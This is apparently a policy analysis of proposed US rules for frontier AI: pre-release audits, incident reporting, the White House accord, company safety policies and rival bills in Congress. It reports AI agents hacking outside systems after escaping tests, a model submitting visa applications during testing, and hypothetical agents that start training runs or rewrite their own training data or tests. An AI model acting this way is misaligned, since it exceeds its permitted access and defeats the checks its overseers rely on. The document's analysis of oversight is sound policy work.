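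Automatic approval after a deadline would create the opposite problem by giving developers a reason to stall. With a 60-day limit, a developer could hand over its most awkward records on day 55, leaving the auditor five days to review them. A sensible rule would start the 60 days only when the auditor had everything it had asked for, and would let the auditor extend the deadline by giving the regulator written reasons.

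The Food and Drug Administration has dealt with a similar backlog. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that help fund its reviewers, and in return the agency has agreed to target dates for its decisions. If it misses a date, the drug is not automatically approved. Congress could copy this system for AI. It could also let a developer release a model to a limited group while a late audit continued, such as a few hundred customers whose use the developer monitors. A limited release would not work for open-weight models, because the developer can't take back the copies.

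The developer will probably also want to keep improving the model while it waits. An auditor's verdict covers only the version it examined, so the developer would have to freeze that version or show that later changes were minor. A digital fingerprint of the weights can prove that the released model is the one the auditor examined, but not that the filters and permissions around it are the same.

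### Testing and disclosure after release

Customers will use a released model in ways that no tester imagined, and its developer will keep adjusting it. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend that auditors periodically examine slow-changing matters such as governance, review the model again after a major change or a serious incident, and use automated monitoring for things that can change overnight, such as the model's configuration.

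Cantwell's call for continuous testing could cover all three, but she has not said what would happen after a bad result. A model must pass the audit before it can go on sale. If testers discover a month later that it can design a pathogen, someone needs the power to restrict it, or the developer could ignore the finding. ARI argues that Congress should establish a fair and clearly defined procedure to prohibit, restrict or pause deployment in the most serious cases.

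The developer would also have to publish the model's potential risks and its mitigation measures. Publishing everything would be a mistake, since an exact description of a weakness can help an attacker. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors publish a redacted report for outsiders and give the full version to the company's board, its executives and, in some cases, regulators. The auditor should help decide what to redact, because a developer with full control would be tempted to remove embarrassing details as well as dangerous ones.

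### Reporting incidents and self-improvement

Incident reports cover failures that testing did not prevent. Most of the incidents Cantwell worries about, such as an agent breaking into another company's network, would be easy to recognise. "Unsafe recursive self-improvement" is much harder to define, because it depends on whether a person gave an instruction.

An engineer who asks a model to speed up some training code has clearly given an instruction, while an agent that starts a training run nobody requested has clearly acted without one. Other cases fall in between. An engineer might tell an agent to improve a model's test scores and go home, and the agent might decide overnight to rewrite the training data, a method that no person chose or checked.

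NIST could avoid arguments about what counts as an instruction by listing events that trigger a report. These might include an agent starting a training run without approval, changing its own training data or the tests used to evaluate it, or using more computing power than its operators allotted. Auditors could check for excess use in the company's computing records, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues want access to them.

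A list like this would still miss gradual change. A developer might hand over a little more of its research to AI each month until no person really understood the work, without ever triggering a reportable event. To address this, ARI's August blueprint would require developers to disclose measurable facts about how people oversee automated AI research and to report any material change within four business days. That deadline is realistic, since public companies in the United States already have four business days to report many important events to investors. But it is far too long when an agent is still loose on someone else's network, and in that case the developer should have to call the government the same day.

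Reporting rules also have to counter the temptation for developers to hide accidents. Aviation offers a good model. American pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake to a confidential program run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty for it. AI developers could similarly face little or no penalty for an accident they reported quickly, and a much larger penalty for one they hid.

### Penalties

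The aide mentioned both civil and criminal penalties, which suit different violations. An agency can impose a civil fine on a company for releasing a model without an audit, even if nobody meant to break the law. Criminal penalties fit individuals who knowingly falsify test results or conceal an incident, because prosecutors usually have to prove what the person knew. The threat of prison could also discourage honest reporting if it applied to ordinary mistakes.

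The size of a fine matters as much as its type. A fine of $1 million a day would take about 7% of the revenue of a developer that earns $5 billion a year. It would take less than 1% from a developer that earns $50 billion, which might well pay it to stay ahead of a competitor. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover for providers of general-purpose models.

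*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, compared seven American programs that make companies follow security standards, in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It also drew on interviews with experts from government and the AI industry. It found that successful programs need an institution with authority and expertise, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and tools to enforce it. Where one of these was weak, fewer companies complied and security gaps were more frequent.

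By that measure, Cantwell's plan is strongest on verification. But its requirements have not been written yet, the institution that would write them is short of money and staff, and the enforcement tools are undecided. The RAND finding suggests that even a very strict audit would not make up for those gaps.

Inspectors can lose the power to enforce standards if Congress lets a program expire, as it did in July 2023 with the federal antiterrorism program for high-risk chemical facilities. Federal health privacy law is a better example for penalties. It sets several levels of fine, from violations that an organisation could not reasonably have known about to willful neglect that it failed to correct.

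Mitch and colleagues outline a government-enforced program for AI security that uses a similar scale. A developer that broke the rules would first have to correct the problem, and could then face rising penalties, public disclosure of its failure and finally a suspension of operations. They rate this program above federal purchasing rules, industry certification and self-regulation for security and likely compliance, but they also rate it as the heaviest burden on industry. These ratings are judgments informed by the case studies, since no such AI program exists to measure. The ratings also concern protection against theft and misuse of models, which experts know much more about than preventing loss of control.

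Their scale would need one change to work for Cantwell's audit. The regulator would need the power to block a dangerous model's release immediately, without first giving the developer time to fix the problem. The government's suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June, without a published test, is a good reason to attach conditions to that power. The law could require the regulator to name the standard that the model failed, and could give the developer a right to a quick appeal before a judge.

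Lawsuits could add pressure where regulators are slow, as long as passing an audit does not automatically protect a developer from liability. CDT warns that badly designed third-party assessment could protect AI companies more than people. A court could treat a clean audit as evidence of care but still hold the developer liable if it misled the auditor or ignored a danger that appeared later.

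## How do mandatory standards differ from what developers have already promised?

Frontier developers have already promised much of what Cantwell wants to require. They have published safety policies, offered the government early access to their models and agreed to hire outside auditors. But a developer can usually rewrite its promises or delay keeping them, and officials rarely have the power to punish it. The promises also overlap, and when Cantwell published her framework, Stiffler described the efforts of the states, the companies and the White House as separate and uncoordinated.

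### The commitments of 2023

In July 2023, the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These included a promise to ensure products are safe before public release, according to ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023). Nvidia and seven other companies joined that September.

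According to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the companies intended to keep these promises only until regulations on substantially the same issues took effect. Three years later, Congress has passed no such regulations. Of the six companies that signed a new agreement with President Trump in September 2026, five had also signed in 2023. The sixth, xAI, was only a few months old at the time.

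### Company safety policies

A company safety policy explains how a developer tests for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers that have published such a policy, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Most of these policies are conditional promises. The developer names a dangerous ability, such as giving a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, sets a threshold for it, and tests its models for that ability. The developer promises that if a model reaches the threshold, it will add specific protections before release, such as filters on biology questions and tighter security around the weights. Weaker models don't require these protections, so the burden on the developer increases with the danger.

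The developer chooses the threshold, runs the test, decides whether the model has passed, and can change the policy. California's law limits this freedom a little, because the state can fine a large developer that breaks its own published policy. But the developer can avoid the fine by weakening the policy first, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

### The confidential federal review

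In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a process for reviewing frontier models. Developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release (De Mooy, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, 2026). The order expressly creates no mandatory licence or permit, and a president generally can't create one without a statute.

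The review process has been only loosely voluntary. De Mooy writes that it ran informally through the summer, driven by government pressure and probably by the companies' judgment that resisting would be worse for them than complying. In the same weeks, the government's export-control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days, and OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 only to a restricted group for two weeks. Other developers had good reason to accept a review that they could legally refuse.

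De Mooy doesn't object to reviewing models before release, but she complains that a developer can't tell in advance whether the review covers its model, when the 30 days begin, or how to appeal. The government also hasn't published its criteria for choosing the roughly 100 organisations that have early access. She points to export controls as a better example. For decades, the government published thresholds, such as encryption key length, so that companies knew their obligations, but kept its assessment methods classified.

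Cantwell's plan could be easier on developers than this process, because they would know the standards in advance and the government would need a legal basis for holding up a release. However, she has not yet set a time limit for the audit, so her plan could also leave a developer waiting indefinitely.

### The White House accord

Reporters mostly call the September 29 agreement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but the signed document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). It is therefore the same text that Londono reviewed for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The president signed it, as did Elon Musk for xAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Dario Amodei for Anthropic and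 Sundar Pichai for Google.

The text fills one page, with a second page for signatures. It asks each company that trains and deploys frontier models to set up "four layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also ensure that models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways.
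2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

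The accord goes further than Cantwell's audit requirement in one respect. Its controls and the outside check on them apply during training, so they would cover an agent that escapes from a test, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Her standards would also apply during training, but her audit would come just before release.

The accord is much weaker on what the auditor checks. The auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what each control is intended to do. If a developer plans to review 1% of its agents' actions for signs of hacking and does so, the auditor could truthfully report that the control works as intended, although nobody reviews the other 99%. Under Cantwell's plan, NIST could set the minimum share, and the auditor would check whether the developer met it.

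The accord also doesn't specify who may serve as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that it doesn't define what qualifications auditors need, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could audit controls it helped design, and two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits, so she has a commercial interest in formal requirements, but she is right about the gap.

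The accord originally had no deadlines, but on December 3 the companies and the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, agreed on some. By December 31, each company is supposed to have an internal safety team, an external auditor and a published roadmap for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The White House used softer wording for the fourth layer, under which each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by the same day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

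The auditors will therefore arrive a month before the companies must settle the minimum standards for the controls under audit. Stan adds that there is no deadline for finishing an audit.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. LaCasse describes the December dates as "binding" in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, but also writes that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed them. Without a known penalty, the dates are closer to targets.

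Still, the administration has put some pressure on the companies. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that in October the task force told them to report and immediately fix any rogue behavior by their products. It did so because an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's leaders warned they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". The leaders are building a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, and have until about February 12 to settle how the government should handle the technology. They did not discuss new laws or rules at their first official meeting.

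### Evaluators inside the companies

Two developers have let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

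Having evaluators inside a company is probably the most valuable voluntary measure, because they can see how the company uses a model months before release. They can also ask why a test result is missing, which is hard for someone who has only a published report.

Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but METR's staff have less authority. A bank can't send its examiners home, and their agency can order it to change its practices. METR's staff can't order changes, and they stay because Anthropic wants them there. They can publish their findings, whereas bank examiners' reports are usually confidential. But publication puts some pressure on a company only if the important parts aren't redacted, and most of the evidence that METR found most informative was redacted from its October assessment of Anthropic's research.

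### What a law would change

The table compares Cantwell's main safety demands with the accord and with current practice.

| Cantwell's demand | White House accord | What companies do now | What would change if it were law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable federal standards | Companies set their own controls, and meet to agree on standards | Follow their own safety policies, which they can amend | NIST would write the standards, and a company could not relax them |
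| Continuous testing | Companies monitor models during training and deployment | Run their own tests, and give the government voluntary access | A company could not withdraw when it expected a bad result |
| Independent audit before release | An outside auditor assesses controls, with no link to release | Anthropic and OpenAI host evaluators; all six signatories are due to hire auditors | A covered model could not go on sale until it passed |
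| Public information on risks | The audit reports go to a board committee | Publish safety policies and reports on major models | Publication would be a duty, with limits on what a company could withhold |
| Incident reports | Companies fix the problems they find | Disclose some incidents, and answer to the task force's October demand | Reporting would be a legal duty, including for unsafe self-improvement |
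| Consequences | None stated | Face lawsuits and some state penalties | A federal agency could punish a breach |

A law would also apply to companies that have not signed anything. Amazon and Microsoft joined the 2023 commitments but are not among the accord's signatories. Microsoft signed the Dumfries House Principles in December, along with Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and Google. The ten broad principles followed a meeting convened by King Charles III, and LaCasse reports that it is unclear whether they are binding. A new developer could sign none of these agreements and still release a frontier model.

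The accord could be a useful first draft of a statute, since its four layers are sensible and six large companies have accepted them. Congress could keep the layers but have the auditor check the controls against NIST's standards instead of against the company's intentions. This would bring the accord much closer to Cantwell's first two principles, provided the audit also determined whether the developer could release the model.

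### How well have the promises worked?

*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses what twelve developers’ safety policies commit them to do. It applies 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it divides responsibility for them among its staff and directors.

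The method makes very different documents comparable, but it only measures what a company has written down. A developer could score well for promising to stop a dangerous project and then continue it, while one with a vague policy might be careful in practice. Evidence about conduct has to come from what developers did when keeping a promise went against their interests. The weights also reflect a judgment about what matters most.

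In May 2025, Anthropic kept an expensive promise by releasing its new model, Claude Opus 4, under stricter safeguards. Its policy required them because Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached the policy's threshold for helping people make chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not shown that the model was dangerous, and a company looking for an excuse could have waited for proof before applying the safeguards.

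Developers have been late on other promises. In February 2025, xAI said it would publish a finished safety policy within three months, but it took six. Google promised in 2023 to publish reports on significant new models. In March 2025, it released a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that it called experimental, and it published the report about three weeks later. These delays were short, but a report published after a model's release can't inform the decision to release it.

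Two changes to the policies themselves are more serious. In April 2025, OpenAI gave itself the option of adjusting its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. This is a reasonable argument about competition, but in making it Anthropic also acknowledged that a single company may drop its promise under competitive pressure.

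Over the past summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed their testing incidents themselves, including four at Anthropic, so they were not trying to hide everything. But in September, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, as Basu (2026) recounts in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. An internal safety team is of limited use if executives can overrule it without anyone above them hearing about it. The accord's board committee could help, as long as the team can report to it directly.

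Broken promises get more attention than kept ones, and these are only a handful of prominent cases, so they can't show what share of promises developers keep. But these cases do suggest that competition can weaken promises, since both OpenAI and Anthropic cited what competitors might do when explaining their changes.

### The case for voluntary rules

Voluntary rules can start quickly. The accord's first deadline falls 93 days after the signing, while Congress would have to pass a law before NIST could begin work on binding standards. According to Duball, House Speaker Mike Johnson argued in September that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the principles and solutions in an earlier report by the House's own AI task force. If he is right, a detailed statute might also become obsolete, whereas a company can replace a useless test the same day. So far, though, companies have mostly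 been quick to make promises, and nobody yet knows when the first audit under the accord will be complete.

Trump told reporters that it is "very hard" for an outsider to get into frontier models because they are so complex. A model's developers do know it best, and the government would struggle to match their salaries. However, METR, Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI already test them, so the models' complexity is a better reason to give outside testers more access than to do without them.

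Voluntary audits have another advantage: they let NIST test methods before making any of them compulsory. If six companies hire different auditors with different methods, NIST can see which ones find serious problems. This comparison would be much more useful if companies had to share their results, including the embarrassing ones. Londono calls the accord a positive step in many ways, but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

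Companies can also be sued under existing law. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action under a California computer crime law over the July break-in. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". The fear of damages gives developers a financial reason to be careful even when nobody inspects them.

The threat of a lawsuit deters least for the catastrophic risks that concern Cantwell, because a company can't pay more than it owns. American regulators commonly value a life saved at around $10 million, and Basu reports that OpenAI was seeking funding at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion. At $10 million each, damages for 140,000 deaths would equal that valuation, and any further harm would cost shareholders nothing more.

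The White House also favors self-regulation on principle. Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", and David Sacks, who advises him on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Zuckerberg and Amodei each called the accord a start. Because the accord mentions possible future legislation, its supporters can treat it as either a finished policy or a first step.

### The case for binding rules

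On September 16, two weeks before the accord, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the leaders of the Senate (ARI, 2026). The signatories included ARI and groups as different as Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Future of Life Institute and the Institute for Family Studies. They asked for mandatory safety standards set by the government, "not AI companies", compulsory independent audits, and the right for states to keep adding their own rules. Cantwell's framework, published three weeks later, includes the first two demands in very similar terms.

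The letter acknowledges progress on voluntary agreements but argues that they "reach only as far as tech companies will allow". It also says that neither the public nor lawmakers have any meaningful insight into what unreleased models can do or whether companies keep their commitments. That was an exaggeration, since developers and evaluators had published a good deal about dangerous abilities and about several of the summer's incidents. The letter's complaint that companies have not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents is better supported, because outsiders mostly learned of those incidents when the companies chose to disclose them.

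Brundage and colleagues want outside audits so that the public does not have to rely on companies "grading their own homework", whatever the companies' intentions. A voluntary audit partly addresses this concern, but only for as long as the company allows it.

Competition is a stronger argument for binding rules because it applies even if every developer is honest and wants to be careful. Suppose two developers could each test a model for two more months. Each puts the benefit of avoiding accidents at $500 million. If both wait, each loses $200 million in delayed sales, which leaves it $300 million better off than if neither had waited. But if only one waits, $1 billion in business moves to its rival, leaving the careful company $500 million worse off and the rival $1 billion better off.

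Each developer does better by releasing early, whatever the other does. If the rival waits, releasing early earns $1 billion instead of $300 million. If the rival releases early, doing the same avoids a $500 million loss. So both release early, although both would prefer that neither did. A promise to wait does not solve this, because each developer has a reason to break it. A law that makes both wait solves the problem and leaves each $300 million better off.

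The figures are invented, and real developers also care about their reputations and may face each other many times, which makes cooperation easier. But the example's structure fits the reasons OpenAI and Anthropic gave for loosening their policies. Duball quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who had the same problem in mind when he called for liability, regulation and "fundamentally changing the race dynamics" behind unsafe decisions.

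Public opinion is closer to the letter than to the accord. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing development would be good, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The poll predates the accord and can't show which policy would work, but it suggests that promises from the same companies will not reassure many people.

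### Developers who ask for regulation

Some developers want at least part of their conduct regulated. In its June blueprint for a federal framework, OpenAI asks Congress for national rules on the gravest risks, with CAISI evaluating the most capable models. The plan's weakest part, as the Institute for Security and Technology's critique pointed out, is that tests for loss of control and self-improvement would come later. The dangers closest to the July break-in would therefore be tested last, using a test OpenAI would help design. Some delay is hard to avoid because the tests are immature, but Congress could require containment and incident reports in the meantime.

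Dario Amodei goes further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), outlining a law that would require frontier developers to assess their risks, accept outside testing and host evaluators inside the company. The government could block risky training, and developers might have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

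Cantwell's audit would not apply to a model that a developer used only in its own research. The waiting period in Amodei's rule would cover such a model, giving evaluators time to examine it before the developer used it to build a successor. The delay would be considerable, because at the pace METR has measured, the length of the tasks that AI models can complete doubles in about 110 days, and a 90-day wait would take up most of that time.

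Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", a term for regulation that serves the industry it is supposed to control, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg*. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps out competitors. If compliance costs $20 million a year, an AI developer with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.04% of it on compliance, while one with $100 million spends 20% and may decide never to enter the market. Anthropic, a leading developer, could benefit if smaller competitors stay out.

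Thresholds are the usual answer to this charge. If a law covers only the most capable models, or companies that spend billions on AI, most start-ups are exempt. The rules would mainly burden firms like Anthropic, and the power to block training could hurt the company that trains the most. The waiting period doesn't obviously protect the leader either, because it would delay whoever first built a much stronger model, and a follower would wait just as long when it reached the same point.

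Capture is also possible without a regulator. Under the accord, six established companies meet to set their own industry's standards, and new competitors have no right to attend. The companies can also try to influence a government that regulates lightly. The Straits Times reports that Greg Brockman and his wife gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. That does not show that the money shaped the accord, but worries about corporate influence apply to self-regulation at least as much as to Amodei's plan.

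Some calls for regulation come from people with less to gain. The 20 organisations behind the September letter do not sell frontier models. LaCasse reports that Bill Gates asked Congress in December for a standalone AI regulator and wrote that although he had always wanted technology to advance as fast as possible, "With AI, my feelings are different." Gates co-founded Microsoft, but a new regulator would be an unlikely way to help the company.

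Sacks's charge is most persuasive about the details of a law. If NIST lacked staff and borrowed its tests from the largest developers, the tests would probably suit the products those developers already sell. If auditors were scarce, a big company could book them a year ahead and leave a smaller rival waiting for permission to release. Congress could prevent much of this by scaling audit fees to revenue, letting a public body assign the auditors, and giving small developers a vote on any committee that advises NIST.

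## How do the rival bills in Congress set safety rules?

Before Cantwell published her framework, other members of Congress had proposed binding rules, including a duty of care for developers, early government access to new models, compulsory testing by the Energy Department, and private verifiers backed by emergency orders. Some of these proposals have full legislative text, so their weaknesses are easier to find than those in her framework.

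### The Senate leaders' draft

The proposal with the most powerful backers is the hardest to examine because its text has not been published. Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota, have been negotiating it. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on September 10 that senators might introduce a bipartisan safety bill as early as the following week, but they were still negotiating at the end of the month.

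*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises the known terms, which come from people who spoke to Reuters, including two Senate aides. Developers would have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge that decision in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have.

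They had not settled who would run the safety tests either. Klobuchar said any agreement must require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. Cruz wants a role for "independent judges", according to Roll Call. A bill could include both, for instance by having government laboratories run the tests and an outside panel interpret the results.

### What a duty of care requires

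A duty of care requires a company to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. The law doesn't list those precautions, so a court decides whether the company did enough, usually after someone has been harmed and sued. A safety standard states the requirements in advance, so an auditor can check whether the company meets them before anyone gets hurt.

The best-known test of reasonableness comes from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is negligent for not taking a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. As a formula, this is B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the loss. Courts seldom have reliable figures for all three, but they weigh the same considerations.

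A duty of care can require more than an industry's usual practice. In 1932, Hand's court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few other tug owners supplied radios, but the court said the whole industry might have been too slow to adopt them. This is valuable for AI because a developer could not defend a poor safeguard merely by showing that its competitors' were equally poor.

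Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would apply a duty of care to the developers of AI chatbots, MeriTalk reports. Courts learn what reasonable care means from a series of cases. Complaints about chatbots are common enough that judges could work this out over time. But a catastrophe caused by a frontier model would be rare, and the first case might come after the disaster that the law was supposed to prevent.

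### A model with a known weakness

Suppose that a week before launch, a developer's testers find a series of prompts that makes a new model write working attack code for water utilities' control systems. A fix would take six weeks and cost $60 million in delayed sales. The developer releases the model on schedule and plans to fix the weakness in an update. An attack during those six weeks would cause $2 billion in damage.

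Under a duty of care alone, the launch could go ahead. There would probably be no lawsuit unless somebody exploited the weakness, in which case the utilities could sue and the court would ask whether the developer should have waited. By Hand's formula, it should have waited if the chance of an attack was above 3%, because 3% of $2 billion is $60 million. The developer's expert might put the chance at 1% and the utilities' expert at 10%. The jury would hear both estimates knowing that the attack had happened, which tends to make the higher one sound more plausible.

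The developer's own records would help the utilities, since the developer could hardly call the attack unforeseeable after its testers had found the weakness. But using these records in court gives developers a reason to search less thoroughly for weaknesses, or to avoid writing down what they find. A court can also treat inadequate testing as negligence, although that is harder to prove than ignoring a written warning.

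Suppose a NIST standard required developers to close every known route to code for attacking critical infrastructure before releasing a model. The auditor would find this fault in the developer's list of open faults and refuse to confirm that the model met the standard. Nobody would have to estimate the chance of an attack. Under Cantwell's plan, the model would stay off the market until the developer had fixed the fault.

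But a fixed standard can delay a launch even when the delay loses more money than it is expected to save. If the true chance of an attack were only 0.1%, the expected damage would be $2 million, and the developer would lose 30 times as much by waiting. A court applying Hand's formula would accept the launch. A standard can also miss a danger that its drafters didn't foresee. If NIST's rule covered power grids and hospitals but left out water utilities, the auditor would have to pass the model, while a duty of care would still cover attacks on water utilities.

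Congress could combine Cantwell's mandatory standards with a duty of care. American courts often treat the breach of a safety statute as negligence in itself, so a company that violated the standards would find it harder to defend itself in a lawsuit. The duty of care would cover dangers the standards don't address.

The Senate draft combines its duty of care with a power to block models, which could stop the water utilities model before launch. But the government would have to learn about the weakness first, and a duty of care doesn't by itself require a developer to report it. Officials would also need to know what counts as "unsafe". Without a published standard, a company could face the same kind of unexplained decision that took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market in June, although it could at least appeal to a court. A duty of care alone also wouldn't meet the request that ARI and its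 allies made to the Senate in September, because it wouldn't require any government body to write standards.

### Warner's bills on early access

Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, has focused on giving the government access to models before release. His Secure A.I. Development Act, from July, would require developers to register frontier models and, at least 21 days before release, give the National Security Agency (NSA) the models' weights and details of how they run. Developers who failed to comply would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026).

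Having the weights is much better than having an account with the developer, because the NSA could fine-tune the model to remove its refusals and then see what a determined attacker could get from a stolen copy. But every additional copy is another target for thieves, so the agency would have to protect its copy at least as well as the developer does.

The minimum fine adds up to $36.5 million over a year, low enough that a large developer could pay it to keep its weights private.

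The bill would also create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board based at NIST. The text from Sen. Warner's office (2026) covers models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or that somebody could modify to do so. Someone would therefore have to test models to find out which ones it covers, which is the usual difficulty with a capability threshold.

On September 24, Warner planned to ask the Senate to pass a different bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, according to *Warner says AI safety can't wait* (Belmore, 2026). The bill would require safety testing of new models before release and set up an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. Developers would have to give access to a model 45 days before release and report incidents within 30 days or, in some cases, 72 hours.

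The 45-day access period is 50% longer than the one in President Trump's June executive order, and developers could not opt out. Forty-five days should be enough to run a large set of automated cyber tests, but not a laboratory trial with novices.

A period of access reduces risk only if somebody can act on the results. In the water utilities case, government testers might find the same weakness in the second week. They could advise the developer, which already knows about the weakness, to wait. But to require a delay, they would need either a standard that the model had failed or an official with the power to delay the release.

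### Compulsory testing in the Energy Department

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create an evaluation program in the Energy Department and require developers of the most advanced systems to take part. They would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that didn't take part could not release its system, and one that broke the rules would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

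The bill only requires developers to take part, although it resembles a licensing system. It sets no score that a system must reach. The developer in the example could cooperate fully, receive a report confirming its model's weakness, and release the model anyway. Cantwell's audit would prevent that, because release would depend on the result.

The bill's lack of a pass mark is defensible because the tests are immature. The Energy Department would first collect evidence and then recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress within 360 days. The department also has weapons scientists and secure laboratories, which NIST lacks. But Congress would have to pass a second law to make the recommendations binding, so developers might remain free for years to release systems that do badly on the tests.

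Sen. Blackburn's broader draft would include a similar program. The table of contents published by her office lists an advanced AI evaluation program, an obligation to participate, and penalties. The draft would thus apply a duty of care to chatbots and require evaluation of the most advanced systems. This division is sensible if ordinary harms are common enough for courts to handle.

### The FRONTIER Act

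The House bill is the most detailed of the alternatives. Jay Obernolte introduced it as H.R. 9925 on July 23 with five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It grew out of a June draft, the Great American AI Act. That draft put its main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill instead divides developers into three groups.

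All frontier developers would have to publish a report on each new model, including the results of any risk assessment made under their safety policies. They would have to tell the Commerce Department about a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

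Large developers would also have to publish a safety policy, undergo a yearly audit, and register with the Commerce Department. Every three months, they would normally send the department a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. Very large developers would have to do all this and hire a licensed verifier.

The July text does not require approval before a model is released. A developer must publish its report "before, or concurrently with" the release. A large developer would also have to register to develop or operate a frontier model, but registration would only require it to name its owners and contacts and pay a fee. The provision does not let the department refuse a registration because a model is dangerous.

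*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, calls it "a visibility bill at heart", with a big stick attached. The description fits, because most of the bill requires developers to show the government and the public what they are doing. The stick is the power to issue emergency orders.

#### Two kinds of audit

The yearly audit would check whether a large developer had followed its own safety policy. The auditor could not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer could not make payment depend on the result. These are good rules, but the developer would still write most of the requirements it was checked against. If its policy allowed 60 days to repair a serious weakness after launch, and it repaired the one in the water utilities example within six weeks, the auditor would report that it had complied.

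To prevent lax policies, the Commerce Department would have to set minimum requirements within 180 days of the bill's passage. According to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, developers' policies would have to meet those requirements. The July text is less clear. It tells the department to write the requirements, but the section that obliges developers to have a policy doesn't mention them. A court would probably infer the connection, but an added sentence in the bill could make it explicit.

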